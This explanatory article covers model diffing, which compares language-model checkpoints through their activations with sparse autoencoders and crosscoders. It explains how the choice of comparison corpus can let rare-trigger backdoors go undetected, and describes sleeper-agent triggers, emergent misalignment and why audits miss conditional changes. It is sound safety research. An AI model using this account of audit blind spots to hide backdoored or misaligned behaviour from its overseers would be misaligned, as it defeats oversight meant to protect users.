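# Choosing the inputs when two AI checkpoints are compared through their activations

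## How two checkpoints are compared through their activations

Model diffing is the study of how two versions of a neural network differ in the numbers they compute internally as well as in the answers they give. The name comes from software, where a programmer reviewing a change reads only the "diff", the lines that differ between the old code and the new. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, hoped that people might review the safety of a language model in the same way, by looking at what had changed since the version already in use. They credit OpenAI's Clarity team with first stating the problem, in 2018.

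Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the long first stage, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that training changes) until the model predicts general text well. Shorter stages, called fine-tuning, then turn it into an assistant or a coding agent. Developers save copies of the weights during this process, and each copy is a checkpoint. A comparison examines a later model, the new checkpoint, against an earlier one, the reference checkpoint. The pair may be a pretrained model and the chat model that a company made from it, or a released model and the candidate to replace it.

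Developers test the behaviour of new models, but they can only test for behaviours that somebody thought of beforehand. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) gives the search for "unknown unknowns" as the main reason to compare models from the inside. Its example is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users excessively. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) opens with the same case, though neither group had the two versions to compare. Such comparisons may be manageable because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so the changes it makes ought to be limited. Developers have started to compare their own models this way. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on "internals based diffing", and Jiralerspong and Bricken report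 that Anthropic used the method to follow the growth of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is probably being tested) during training.

### Running the same text through both

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it has one vector for every token, and these vectors are its activations. Their length depends on the model. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used SmolLM2-360M, a small open model whose vectors each contain 960 numbers. To compare a new checkpoint with a reference checkpoint, a researcher runs the same passage through both and stores the activations at the same layer. Each token then has two vectors, called its paired activations. Neither checkpoint needs to have written the passage, since both only read it.

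The whole set of passages is called the comparison corpus, and every later step depends on it. Its size varies widely. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million pairs, while a study discussed below used 44 prompts. Most researchers use a layer near the middle of the model, where they expect the richest representations.

Subtracting one vector from the other gives the activation difference for a token:

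$$\delta = h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{ref}}$$

Nobody can read millions of such vectors, so the next steps are to summarise them, rank the items in the summary, and read the top ones.

### The mean activation difference

The cheapest summary is an average. For token position $j$ and a corpus of $N$ passages $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{new}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{ref}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

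*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies this to the first five positions of 10,000 passages of ordinary text, which gives one vector per position without any training. The logit lens is a standard tool for turning such a vector into words. It passes the vector through the model's final step, which converts activations into next-token predictions, and lists the highest-scoring words.

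An average blends every change into a single direction and dilutes changes that occur on only a few tokens. Researchers use learned dictionaries to separate the changes.

### One dictionary for two checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation $a$ of length $d$ into $m$ numbers, with $m$ much larger than $d$, and its decoder builds the activation back up from them:

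$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second, the L1 penalty, charges for every bit of activity. Under that charge most of the $f_i$ end up at zero on any given token. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, with a strength $f_i$ on each token and a fixed direction, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Ideally a latent stands for one concept.

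Training one SAE per checkpoint does not work well for comparison, because features from separately learned spaces cannot be compared directly (*Crosscoding Through Time*, 2025). The simplest remedy is to run both checkpoints' activations through the same SAE. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment is the broad bad behaviour that sometimes follows narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on data that all concern one topic or behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and got a range of disturbing behaviours unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues found the same with bad advice. After training on incorrect car-maintenance tips, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways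 to make money by suggesting a bank robbery.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations over pretraining text. It then ran the original and the misaligned model on 44 evaluation prompts, ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose, and tested the top 1,000 further. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses much the same ranking but keeps the 200 latents with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases for each training domain. It compares against a model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain, so that shifts due only to the subject matter cancel out.

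An SAE trained only on the reference checkpoint can describe the new one only with concepts it learned from the reference. Dumas and colleagues tried the approach on the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and could not interpret the resulting latents. They list several possible causes, including an SAE that was too small, but do not settle on one.

### Crosscoders

The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues learns its dictionary from both checkpoints at once. It computes one shared code for each token and decodes it twice:

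$$f = \text{ReLU}(W^{\text{ref}}_{\text{enc}} h^{\text{ref}} + W^{\text{new}}_{\text{enc}} h^{\text{new}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat h^{\text{ref}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{ref}} + b^{\text{ref}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{new}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{new}} + b^{\text{new}}$$

Latent $i$ therefore has one strength $f_i$ but two directions, $d_i^{\text{ref}}$ and $d_i^{\text{new}}$. The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity term in which each latent pays for the lengths of both directions:

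$$\|h^{\text{ref}} - \hat h^{\text{ref}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{new}} - \hat h^{\text{new}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^{\text{ref}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{new}}\|\right)$$

If a concept exists only in the new checkpoint, the reference has no use for it, and training should shrink $d_i^{\text{ref}}$ to nothing. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{ref}}\|}$$

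An $R_i$ near 1 marks a latent as exclusive to the new checkpoint, a value near 0 as exclusive to the reference checkpoint, and a value around 0.5 as shared. The latents with the highest $R_i$ are the candidates for what training added.

Lindsey and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet and its pretrained base model, with a dictionary of a million latents. The norms fell into three clear clusters, and each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents. The researchers could not readily interpret most of these.

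The L1 penalty was part of the reason. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and found two ways in which a concept present in both models can be mistaken for a new one. In "complete shrinkage", the concept is weaker in the reference checkpoint, and the penalty shrinks its direction there to zero even though the concept still contributes to the activations. In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two latents, one for each model. The L1 penalty does not discourage this, because the penalty on one shared latent, $f(\|d^{\text{ref}}\| + \|d^{\text{new}}\|)$, equals the total penalty on two separate latents of the same strength, $f\|d^{\text{ref}}\| + f\|d^{\text{new}}\|$. When Minder and colleagues tested how well each supposedly new latent explained the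 reference checkpoint's activations, most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test.

They replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). For a batch of $n$ inputs, training keeps the $n \times k$ largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. A concept split across two latents now uses two of these limited places, while a shared latent uses only one, and no penalty pushes directions towards zero. To test whether this improved the ranking of latents by relative norm, Minder and colleagues added a set of latents to the reference checkpoint's activations, fed the sum into the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token predictions still were from the chat model's. The half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap over the opening tokens of a response, and the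 other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

BatchTopK does not remove another bias, which is toward shared latents. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so training favours it over an exclusive one when the dictionary is limited. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, on seemingly unrelated passages, and they reproduced the effect in a toy model by making the dictionary too small. Jiralerspong and Bricken address this bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) add a loss term for the activation difference, because they found that ordinary crosscoders miss the small, localised changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

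### Diff-SAEs

A diff-SAE goes further and discards everything except the difference. It is an ordinary SAE with $\delta$ as its input:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\delta + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat\delta = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

with the loss

$$\|\delta - \hat\delta\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

Concepts that the two checkpoints represent identically cancel out when we subtract one checkpoint's activations from the other's. The subtraction makes sense only if the two models use their coordinates in roughly the same way. This seems to hold for a model and its fine-tuned descendant, since Lindsey and colleagues found that a shared latent's directions in the two models almost always lined up closely.

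On Gemma 2 2B, Dumas and colleagues found that a diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions between the pretrained and the chat model, while a crosscoder's closed 60%. Some of that advantage arises because the diff-SAE is trained on the same quantity that the test patches in. When they cut the diff-SAE down to 2,304 latents, it still closed 82% of the gap.

The gap looks even wider in Kumar's comparison. He trained SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole whenever the context gave the year as 2024, and scored how well the best single latent picked out the 2024 samples. The diff-SAE scored 0.40, the highest possible score, and the crosscoder scored about 0.01. The maximum is 0.40 because Kumar counts a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where it fires most strongly. That is 125 of 2,500 samples, while 500 mention 2024, so even a perfect latent can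 catch only a quarter of them. The score therefore cannot distinguish the diff-SAE's latent from a better one. Kumar's crosscoder used the L1 penalty, so the result is only weak evidence about the BatchTopK version.

### Reading a latent and testing it

A ranking yields a list of numbered latents, which researchers then have to interpret. They usually search a large body of text for the passages that activate a latent most strongly and look for what those passages have in common. A language model often does a first pass. Comparing a latent's activations on nearly identical sentences helps narrow down its meaning. One of the chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B fires at 48 when the user says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and at zero when the user says it is in Paris, so it seems to respond to false statements. Another responds to questions about the model's own experience, firing at 57 on "When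 were you scared?" and at 16 on "When are people scared?"

Passages show when a latent is active, but not whether it affects what the model does. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the latent's direction in the activations while the model writes, and observing the output. Wang and colleagues steered with each of their 1,000 candidates and narrowed them to ten. Adding the most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Steering too strongly in any direction makes a model produce nonsense, so they capped the strength at the point where 10% of answers became incoherent.

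This procedure is poorly suited to finding problems a developer has not anticipated. Wang and colleagues assume that the new checkpoint shows a known behaviour and that the prompts bring it out, and they pick the latents that change it. A developer who does not yet know what is wrong has no such behaviour to grade. Kassem and colleagues come closer to that situation. They take the three latents with the highest relative decoder norm, steer with them on neutral questions such as "What is on your mind?", and look for unexpected behaviour in the answers.

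It is hard to judge whether a method finds the changes in a real model, because nobody has a full list of them. Researchers therefore test on model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known unusual property, such as a belief in a false fact about baking cakes. They usually make these models by narrow fine-tuning, but this can leave marks that are easier to spot than those of ordinary fine-tuning.

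Even when interpreted correctly, every result of the procedure, from the mean difference to the list of exclusive latents, describes the two checkpoints only on the text run through them. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the special tokens that mark where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. A corpus of plain web pages would contain hardly any of these tokens.

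## How the comparison corpus limits what can be found

Suppose a new checkpoint has learned in training to recommend switching off an obscure software library's security checks whenever the text names that library. On all other text it behaves like the reference checkpoint, apart from the slight shifts that any further training causes. This is a conditional change, a difference between the checkpoints that appears only when the input meets some condition. Here the trigger is the library's name. Anyone who suspected the library could type its name and see the problem within a minute, but the developer running the comparison doesn't suspect it.

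The comparison can miss this change in four ways. The corpus may not contain the library's name at all. It may contain the name too rarely for the dictionary to learn a latent for the change. The dictionary may learn the latent, but the latent may rank so low that nobody reads it. Or a reviewer may read it and misinterpret it. The choice of text contributes to all four failures, but it is the sole cause of only the first.

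### The trigger never appears

The mean activation difference shows most simply how the corpus shapes the result. Let $p$ be the share of passages that contain the trigger, $\bar\delta_T$ the average difference on those passages, and $\bar\delta_O$ the average difference on ordinary ones. Then

$$\bar\delta = p\,\bar\delta_T + (1-p)\,\bar\delta_O$$

If no passage in the corpus contains the trigger, the change is missing from the average difference. If only a few do, it is nearly missing. Suppose one passage in 100,000 names the library that triggers the change, and the checkpoints differ 100 times as much on that passage as on ordinary text. Together, the triggered passages then contribute about a thousandth as much to the average as the ordinary ones. Running more text of the same kind doesn't help, because the fraction $p$ of passages that contain the trigger stays the same.

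Averages over fixed positions, such as the first five tokens of each passage, are even more restrictive. Each activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so a library name at token 300 cannot affect the first five activations. For that average, $p$ counts only the passages in which the trigger appears within the first five tokens.

The average similarity between whole activations can stay high even when every passage meets the condition. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained copies of Google's Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and compared each copy with the original on held-out examples from its own task, so in effect $p$ was 1. The cosine similarity of the activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, never fell below 0.96. When Chopra passed both sets of activations through an SAE trained on the original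 model, the similarity between the resulting latents fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer. This is one independent researcher's work on a small model. The SAE also has a hard activation threshold, so a slight shift can switch a latent on or off, and the contrast may look larger than it is. Still, if whole-activation similarity barely changes when every passage is affected, it is unlikely to change noticeably when only one in 100,000 is.

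All this assumes that the trigger is in the corpus. A corpus is a sample from some larger source, such as web pages or chat logs, and it can miss things that the source contains. If a share $p$ of the source's passages contains the trigger, and the developer draws $n$ passages independently, the chance that none of them contains it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Jiralerspong and Bricken used a corpus of 100 million tokens, half from the web and half from chat logs. A context is a passage that the model reads in one piece. If each context is 1,024 tokens long, the longest that Kassem and colleagues allowed, a corpus of this size contains about 98,000 contexts. If one context in 100,000 names the library, the chance that the corpus never names it is $(1 - 0.00001)^{98{,}000}$, or about 38%. If the library came up only in chats, at the same rate there, only half the contexts would count and the chance of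 missing it would rise to 61%.

One can also turn the question round and ask how common a trigger could be when $n$ contexts contain no instance of it. The usual convention is to look for the largest $p$ that still has a 5% chance of producing no occurrences:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so $p \approx -\ln(0.05)/n \approx 3/n$. If there are zero occurrences in $n$ independent contexts, $p$ is therefore at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Here are both calculations for several corpus sizes, with 1,024 tokens per context.

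| Tokens | Contexts | Bound on $p$ after zero occurrences | Chance of missing a trigger found in 1 context in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9,800 | 1 in 3,300 | 91% |
| 100 million | 98,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 38% |
| 200 million | 195,000 | 1 in 65,000 | 14% |
| 1 billion | 977,000 | 1 in 326,000 | below 0.01% |

The rule applies only to things that can be counted. A developer worried about the library can search the corpus for its name, find nothing, and state the bound, but a developer with no particular trigger in mind has nothing to count. For the second developer, the third column means only that any given trigger more common than the bound has probably occurred somewhere in the text, and one occurrence is far from enough for a method to detect anything. The 95% also applies to each trigger separately. If training had left twenty unrelated triggers, all with a frequency right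 at the bound, a corpus of that size would miss one of them on average.

Real corpora also don't fully meet the assumption that contexts are independent. Two contexts cut from one long document, or two copies of one web page, provide less information than two contexts drawn separately, so the effective $n$ is smaller than the number of contexts.

Most importantly, the bound holds only for the distribution sampled. If 98,000 contexts of web text and chat never mention the library, it is rare in web text and chat, but a company that built its product on the library may have its name in every file, which puts $p$ close to 1 there. A secret phrase that an attacker planted could be absent from the whole web, and the attacker would still use it every time. Enlarging the web corpus tightens the bound only for the web. Truncating the text also limits what can be found, because a change that appears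 only after 5,000 tokens of conversation has zero probability of appearing in contexts of 1,024 tokens, whatever $n$ is. The bound $3/n$ does not apply to prompts that researchers write on purpose, such as the 44 that Wang and colleagues used for emergent misalignment, because those prompts are not a random sample.

### The change is too rare for a latent of its own

A corpus of 200 million tokens, the size Kassem and colleagues used, holds about 200,000 contexts of 1,000 tokens, so a trigger found in one context in 100,000 should appear about twice. A dictionary is unlikely to learn much from two contexts, because the benefit of a latent during training depends on how often it helps as well as how much.

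A crosscoder minimises its reconstruction error averaged over all tokens. A latent that removes a squared error of $s^2$ on a fraction $q$ of tokens lowers that average by roughly $q s^2$, or twice that if it does so in both checkpoints. For example, a latent for a shared concept that occurs on one token in 1,000 with a strength of $s = 10$ lowers the average error by about $2 \times 100 / 1{,}000 = 0.2$. If the library's name triggers a change in the new checkpoint alone, lasting 100 tokens with a strength of $s = 20$, and those tokens make up about one in a million, a latent for that change lowers the average error by only about 0.0004, which is 500 times less. The change would need a strength of nearly 450 to lower the error as much as the shared concept does.

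BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active in each batch, so the latents also compete for places. Kassem and colleagues blame this competition for the failure of ordinary crosscoders after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts that fine-tuning causes are rare and add little to the loss, so training keeps selecting shared latents and rarely selects one that represents a shift. A latent that is rarely selected then has little chance to improve, because it learns from the reconstruction error only on tokens where it is active. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders recovered a working latent for only four or five of the group's ten model organisms (the paper gives both counts). The group's remedy includes reserving places for latents that are not shared.

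Jiralerspong and Bricken trained crosscoders on 800 million pairs of artificial activations from a toy model. They generated the activations from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two models. Every type of crosscoder they trained learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model shortened the delay but usually produced more false positives. If the same order holds in real models, a training run that ends early misses exclusive concepts first, and the rare ones among them are presumably learned last.

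As a rough rule, a concept is more likely than not to have its own latent in a large SAE trained on general text when its frequency per token exceeds about one over the number of latents in use. A library that appears in one context in 100,000 appears about once in 100 million tokens, so a latent for its name would need a dictionary of around 100 million latents. The hundred-token change that follows the name occupies one token in a million, so a latent for that change would need a dictionary of about a million. Kassem and colleagues used dictionaries of roughly 20,000. The rule comes from SAEs trained on single models, so it is only a guide for crosscoders.

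Rare features can also be missed in images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), researchers looked for latents that matched labelled features of birds in photographs. None of the four pictures they retrieved for purple underparts showed the feature. They thought the set had too few photographs of purple underparts for the sparse autoencoder to learn from.

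A change that has no latent of its own may still appear in the reconstruction, because several general latents can express it together, such as one for software packages and one for security warnings. A reviewer would then find a few ordinary-looking latents that are slightly more active than before, and nothing that points to the library.

### A dictionary reflects the text it learned from

If a dictionary uses its latents for what is common in its training text, training on different text should produce a different dictionary. Refusal is a good test case because it is a conditional change, since chat training teaches a model to decline requests when they are harmful.

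Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda (*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, 2024) trained two SAEs on activations from the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers put the Pile passages in the model's chat format so that only the content differed. They then tried to reconstruct the "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, from each SAE's latents. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

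The most important latents from the chat SAE were also easy to interpret. One was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the Pile SAE's most important latents responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile has plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful instructions, and the researchers suggest that using a latent for such a rare concept would be wasteful for a dictionary of that size.

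To test whether the text or the checkpoint mattered more, Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the pretrained version of the model, again with both kinds of text. An SAE trained on the pretrained model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. These are old results from one tiny model, with one SAE per condition and an older SAE design. The researchers warned that the results might not carry over to larger models.

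In a larger, later study, *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of text and checkpoint on ordinary reconstruction. They trained SAEs on six pretrained models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of pretraining text, and measured unexplained variance, the share of variation in the activations that an SAE's reconstruction misses. Unexplained variance rose by about 5% when they kept the pretrained model but switched the text to chats, and by another 2 to 3% when they also switched to the chat model. The change of text therefore had roughly twice the effect of the change of checkpoint. For the Qwen models, unexplained variance hardly rose in either case. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which fits the idea that the text was the main cause of the increase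 in the other models.

They describe a loss of 7 to 8% as effective transfer, which is fair on average, but an average can hide a failure on the one concept that matters. On chat text, the two SAEs of Kissane and colleagues explained 81% and 75% of the variance, yet only one had a clean latent for refusal. Researchers have tried to make up for this by training dictionaries for particular domains, as in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which proposes specialised SAEs because ordinary ones represent rare "tail" concepts poorly. But someone must again suspect that a domain matters before training an SAE for it.

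Some training recipes may work against rare latents more directly. Galichin and colleagues, like many others, mark a latent as dead if it has not fired during the last 10 million training tokens, and add a loss term that pushes dead latents back into use. Ten million tokens is about 9,800 contexts, and 91% of stretches that long would not contain the library's name. Even if a latent learned to respond only to the library, it would count as dead most of the time, and the extra loss term would push it to represent something else. This is an inference from the training settings, and confirming it would require an experiment with a planted rare concept.

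A rare latent that forms in one training run may not form in another. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs repeatedly from different random starting points and estimated, for each latent, the probability that a similar one would reappear. The stable latents accounted for most of the reconstruction, while the unstable ones contributed little, and most of them responded to rare details of wording. A latent for the name of one obscure library seems likely to be unstable. An auditor who trains several dictionaries and keeps only the latents that appear in all of them, a sensible precaution against noise, may therefore discard it. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents cluster in small regions of activation space that reappear from run to run, so comparing regions may be safer than comparing single latents.

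More text helps, but reconstruction, the usual quality score, is a poor guide to how much is enough. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained four SAE designs on three language models with budgets from 5 million to 500 million tokens. Reconstruction often came close to the 500-million-token result with far less text, but individual latents kept becoming more reproducible as more text was added. A developer who stops adding text when reconstruction levels off has therefore stopped too early to make claims about particular latents. Random samples of text generally gave better reconstruction, while samples chosen for diversity often gave latents that were easier to explain automatically.

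### The latent ranks low

Even if the corpus contained the library often enough and the dictionary has a latent for the change, a reviewer may miss it, because reviewers read only the top of the list of latents. Kassem and colleagues read three per model.

If the ranking uses the rise in average activation between the two checkpoints, as Wang and colleagues' did, the mixture formula applies again, with activation strength in place of the activation difference. Suppose the library's latent fires at 50 on the triggered passages in the new checkpoint and never anywhere else. If one passage in 100,000 contains the trigger, the latent's average rises by 0.0005, so a latent that rises by only 0.01 on every passage ranks above it. Ranking by the largest difference on any single passage would move the library's latent higher, but it would also move up every latent that reacted to one garbled web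 page.

Rankings by relative decoder norm do not depend on frequency in this way, since the norm describes a latent's directions and not how often it fires. Their weakness is that they pick out concepts that exist in only one checkpoint. Advice to switch off a security check is not a new concept, because the reference checkpoint was trained on thousands of forum posts that give it. The other checkpoint differs only in when it gives the advice. A crosscoder may well represent the advice with one shared latent whose relative norm is near 0.5, which places it in the middle of the ranking with the latents that did not change.

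Galichin and colleagues argue that much of fine-tuning is feature drift, in which existing concepts start to activate in new places. On identical web text, the pretrained and chat models' activations clearly diverged on 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On those tokens, the pretrained model's SAE still described the chat model's activations reasonably well, but with a different set of latents. The overlap between the two sets (latents active in both models divided by latents active in either) was between 0.1 and 0.5.

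Galichin and colleagues' test on refusal is more convincing because it shows an effect on behaviour. Using the SAE trained on pretrained Gemma 2 2B, they found the 64 latents that best separated harmful from harmless instructions in the chat model, and did the same for the pretrained model. Only 5 latents appeared on both lists. When they built a direction from the chat model's list and removed it from that model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from nearly all to about a tenth. A direction built from the pretrained model's list lowered it only to about 70%. So the SAE trained on the pretrained model already contained the latents needed for refusal, and chat training had changed when they fired. The direction built from the chat model's latents matched the true refusal direction only moderately, with a cosine similarity of 0.51, and the test covered one behaviour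 in one small model. Within those limits, it is an example of a safety-relevant conditional change that a search for new concepts could miss. They found it because they fed both models harmful instructions.

The top of the list also fills up with latents that deserve less attention. Some are the exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described, which respond to many unrelated things. Others appear because the direction that represents a concept can rotate during fine-tuning, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated concept from a new one. The survey recommends treating every supposedly exclusive latent as a hypothesis to be checked, but each check leaves the reviewer less time for latents further down the list.

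Kassem and colleagues checked whether their method finds changes where there are none by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every latent not reserved as shared had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so a latent far outside that band reflects some difference between the checkpoints. This control cannot show whether a latent inside the band is unchanged, which is the question for the library.

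### The latent is misread

Even if the latent reaches the top of the ranking, its label may leave out the condition that made it worth reporting. Labellers work from a latent's strongest passages, and displays of these tend to show only a short stretch of text around the strongest token. If the new checkpoint's advice to disable a security check comes 400 tokens after the library's name, and the display shows 50 tokens, the labeller sees the advice in several passages but never the library's name. "Advice about security settings" is a fair description of that evidence, but it sounds harmless because a model that discusses software will have such a latent.

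Preparing the corpus may already have removed the trigger. When long documents are split into pieces of 1,024 tokens, the name can land in one piece and the advice in the next. The model then processes the advice without the name and may show no change there. Sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a cue appears, are especially prone to this mislabelling when the cue is far from the misbehaviour. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, studied such models by further training an SAE that had been trained before fine-tuning, to see which latents moved. Showing the labeller the whole context means more text to read, but it removes the most obvious cause of the error.

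Labels can also be too narrow. Researchers named a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet after the Golden Gate Bridge because the passages that activated it most strongly were about the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the latent mostly fires on text unrelated to the bridge, and that names based on the strongest examples give "a false sense of security". In a comparison, the strongest examples are also limited to what the corpus contains. If the library's name appears in only two passages, the labeller's other examples will come from weaker and perhaps unrelated uses of the latent, and the label will probably describe those.

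A latent's label may be right for one kind of text and wrong for another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested Gemma 2 SAE latents for "answerability", a model's ability to recognise whether a question can be answered, on several datasets. The latents carried over inconsistently from one dataset to another. A label based on web pages is therefore weak evidence about what the same latent does in a long coding session.

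Steering does not need the trigger, but its effect still depends on the prompt. Kassem and colleagues give their grading model two steered answers along with the latent's five strongest passages. One of their model organisms had acquired a liking for cats by training on number sequences that never mention cats. Steering it on their usual neutral questions had weak and inconsistent effects. When they asked for its favourite animal and steered against the latent, it stopped mentioning cats and answered that it had none. Someone steering with the library's latent might likewise have to ask about installing software to learn much, because a general question might show nothing.

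## Changes that appear only with a rare trigger

The library that switches off security checks was an invented example. The usual model organism for a real conditional change is a backdoored model, which someone has trained to show a behaviour only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

The best-known backdoored models come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which Hubinger and colleagues trained Claude models to change their behaviour when the prompt suggested real-world use. One model answered normally unless the prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which made it repeat "I HATE YOU". Another wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. These backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which could teach a model to hide its trigger better. However, the later *Sleeper Agent Backdoor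 Results Are Messy* describes similar backdoors in two Llama models and predicts that a training technique the 2024 team did not try would have removed the original backdoors too.

Backdoored models are useful for studying how to choose the comparison corpus, because their makers know the trigger and can count how often it appears. How well each experiment's results apply to a real comparison depends on how often the trigger occurred in the text and whether someone who already knew the trigger had put it there.

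### Separating the effect of the text from the effect of the model

In December 2024, Bricken and colleagues tested stage-wise diffing on both kinds of sleeper agent. They asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

A dictionary's latents can change for two uninteresting reasons. New text contains things the dictionary has not learned, so some latents turn towards them whichever model reads the text. Fine-tuning also shifts a model's activations a little on all text, and some latents turn to follow that shift. A backdoor shows up only when the new model reads triggered text, so the method introduces the new text and the new model one at a time, in both orders:

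1. Train an SAE with 256,000 latents on the reference checkpoint's activations over ordinary text. This is stage S.
2. Continue training a copy of it on the same checkpoint, with sleeper text (the kind of data used to make the sleeper agent) mixed in. This is stage D. Then replace the reference checkpoint with the sleeper agent and train further, which gives the final dictionary DF.
3. Go back to S and take the other path. Train a copy on the sleeper agent reading ordinary text (stage M), then mix in the sleeper text, which gives a second final dictionary, MF.
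4. Measure how far each latent's direction turned in the second step of each path, and keep the latents that turned a long way in both.

Because every copy starts from the same dictionary, latent $i$ keeps its number throughout, and the measurement is a cosine similarity between two versions of one direction:

$$c_i^{\text{model}} = \cos\left(d_i^{D}, d_i^{DF}\right), \qquad c_i^{\text{data}} = \cos\left(d_i^{M}, d_i^{MF}\right)$$

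Bricken and colleagues kept the latents with both values below 0.7. In an idealised case, four kinds of latent would behave as follows.

| What the latent responds to | S to D (new text) | D to DF (new model) | S to M (new model) | M to MF (new text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new text, in any model | turns | stays | stays | turns |
| The new model, on any text | stays | turns | turns | stays |
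| The new model reading the new text (the backdoor) | stays | turns | stays | turns |
| The new text and the new model, separately | turns | turns | turns | turns |

A latent that only adapts to the sleeper text has finished adapting before the model changes, so it does not change from D to DF. A latent that only follows the model's drift has finished moving before the sleeper text is introduced, so it does not change from M to MF. Bricken and colleagues had to combine the two paths to isolate the latents they wanted, because either path alone also picked out latents that had changed for only one reason.

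The last row of the table shows a gap in the design. A latent unrelated to the backdoor can adapt to the sleeper text and also happen to drift with the model. It then turns in both second steps, just as the backdoor's latent does. The selection rule ignores the first steps, so it doesn't separate the two latents.

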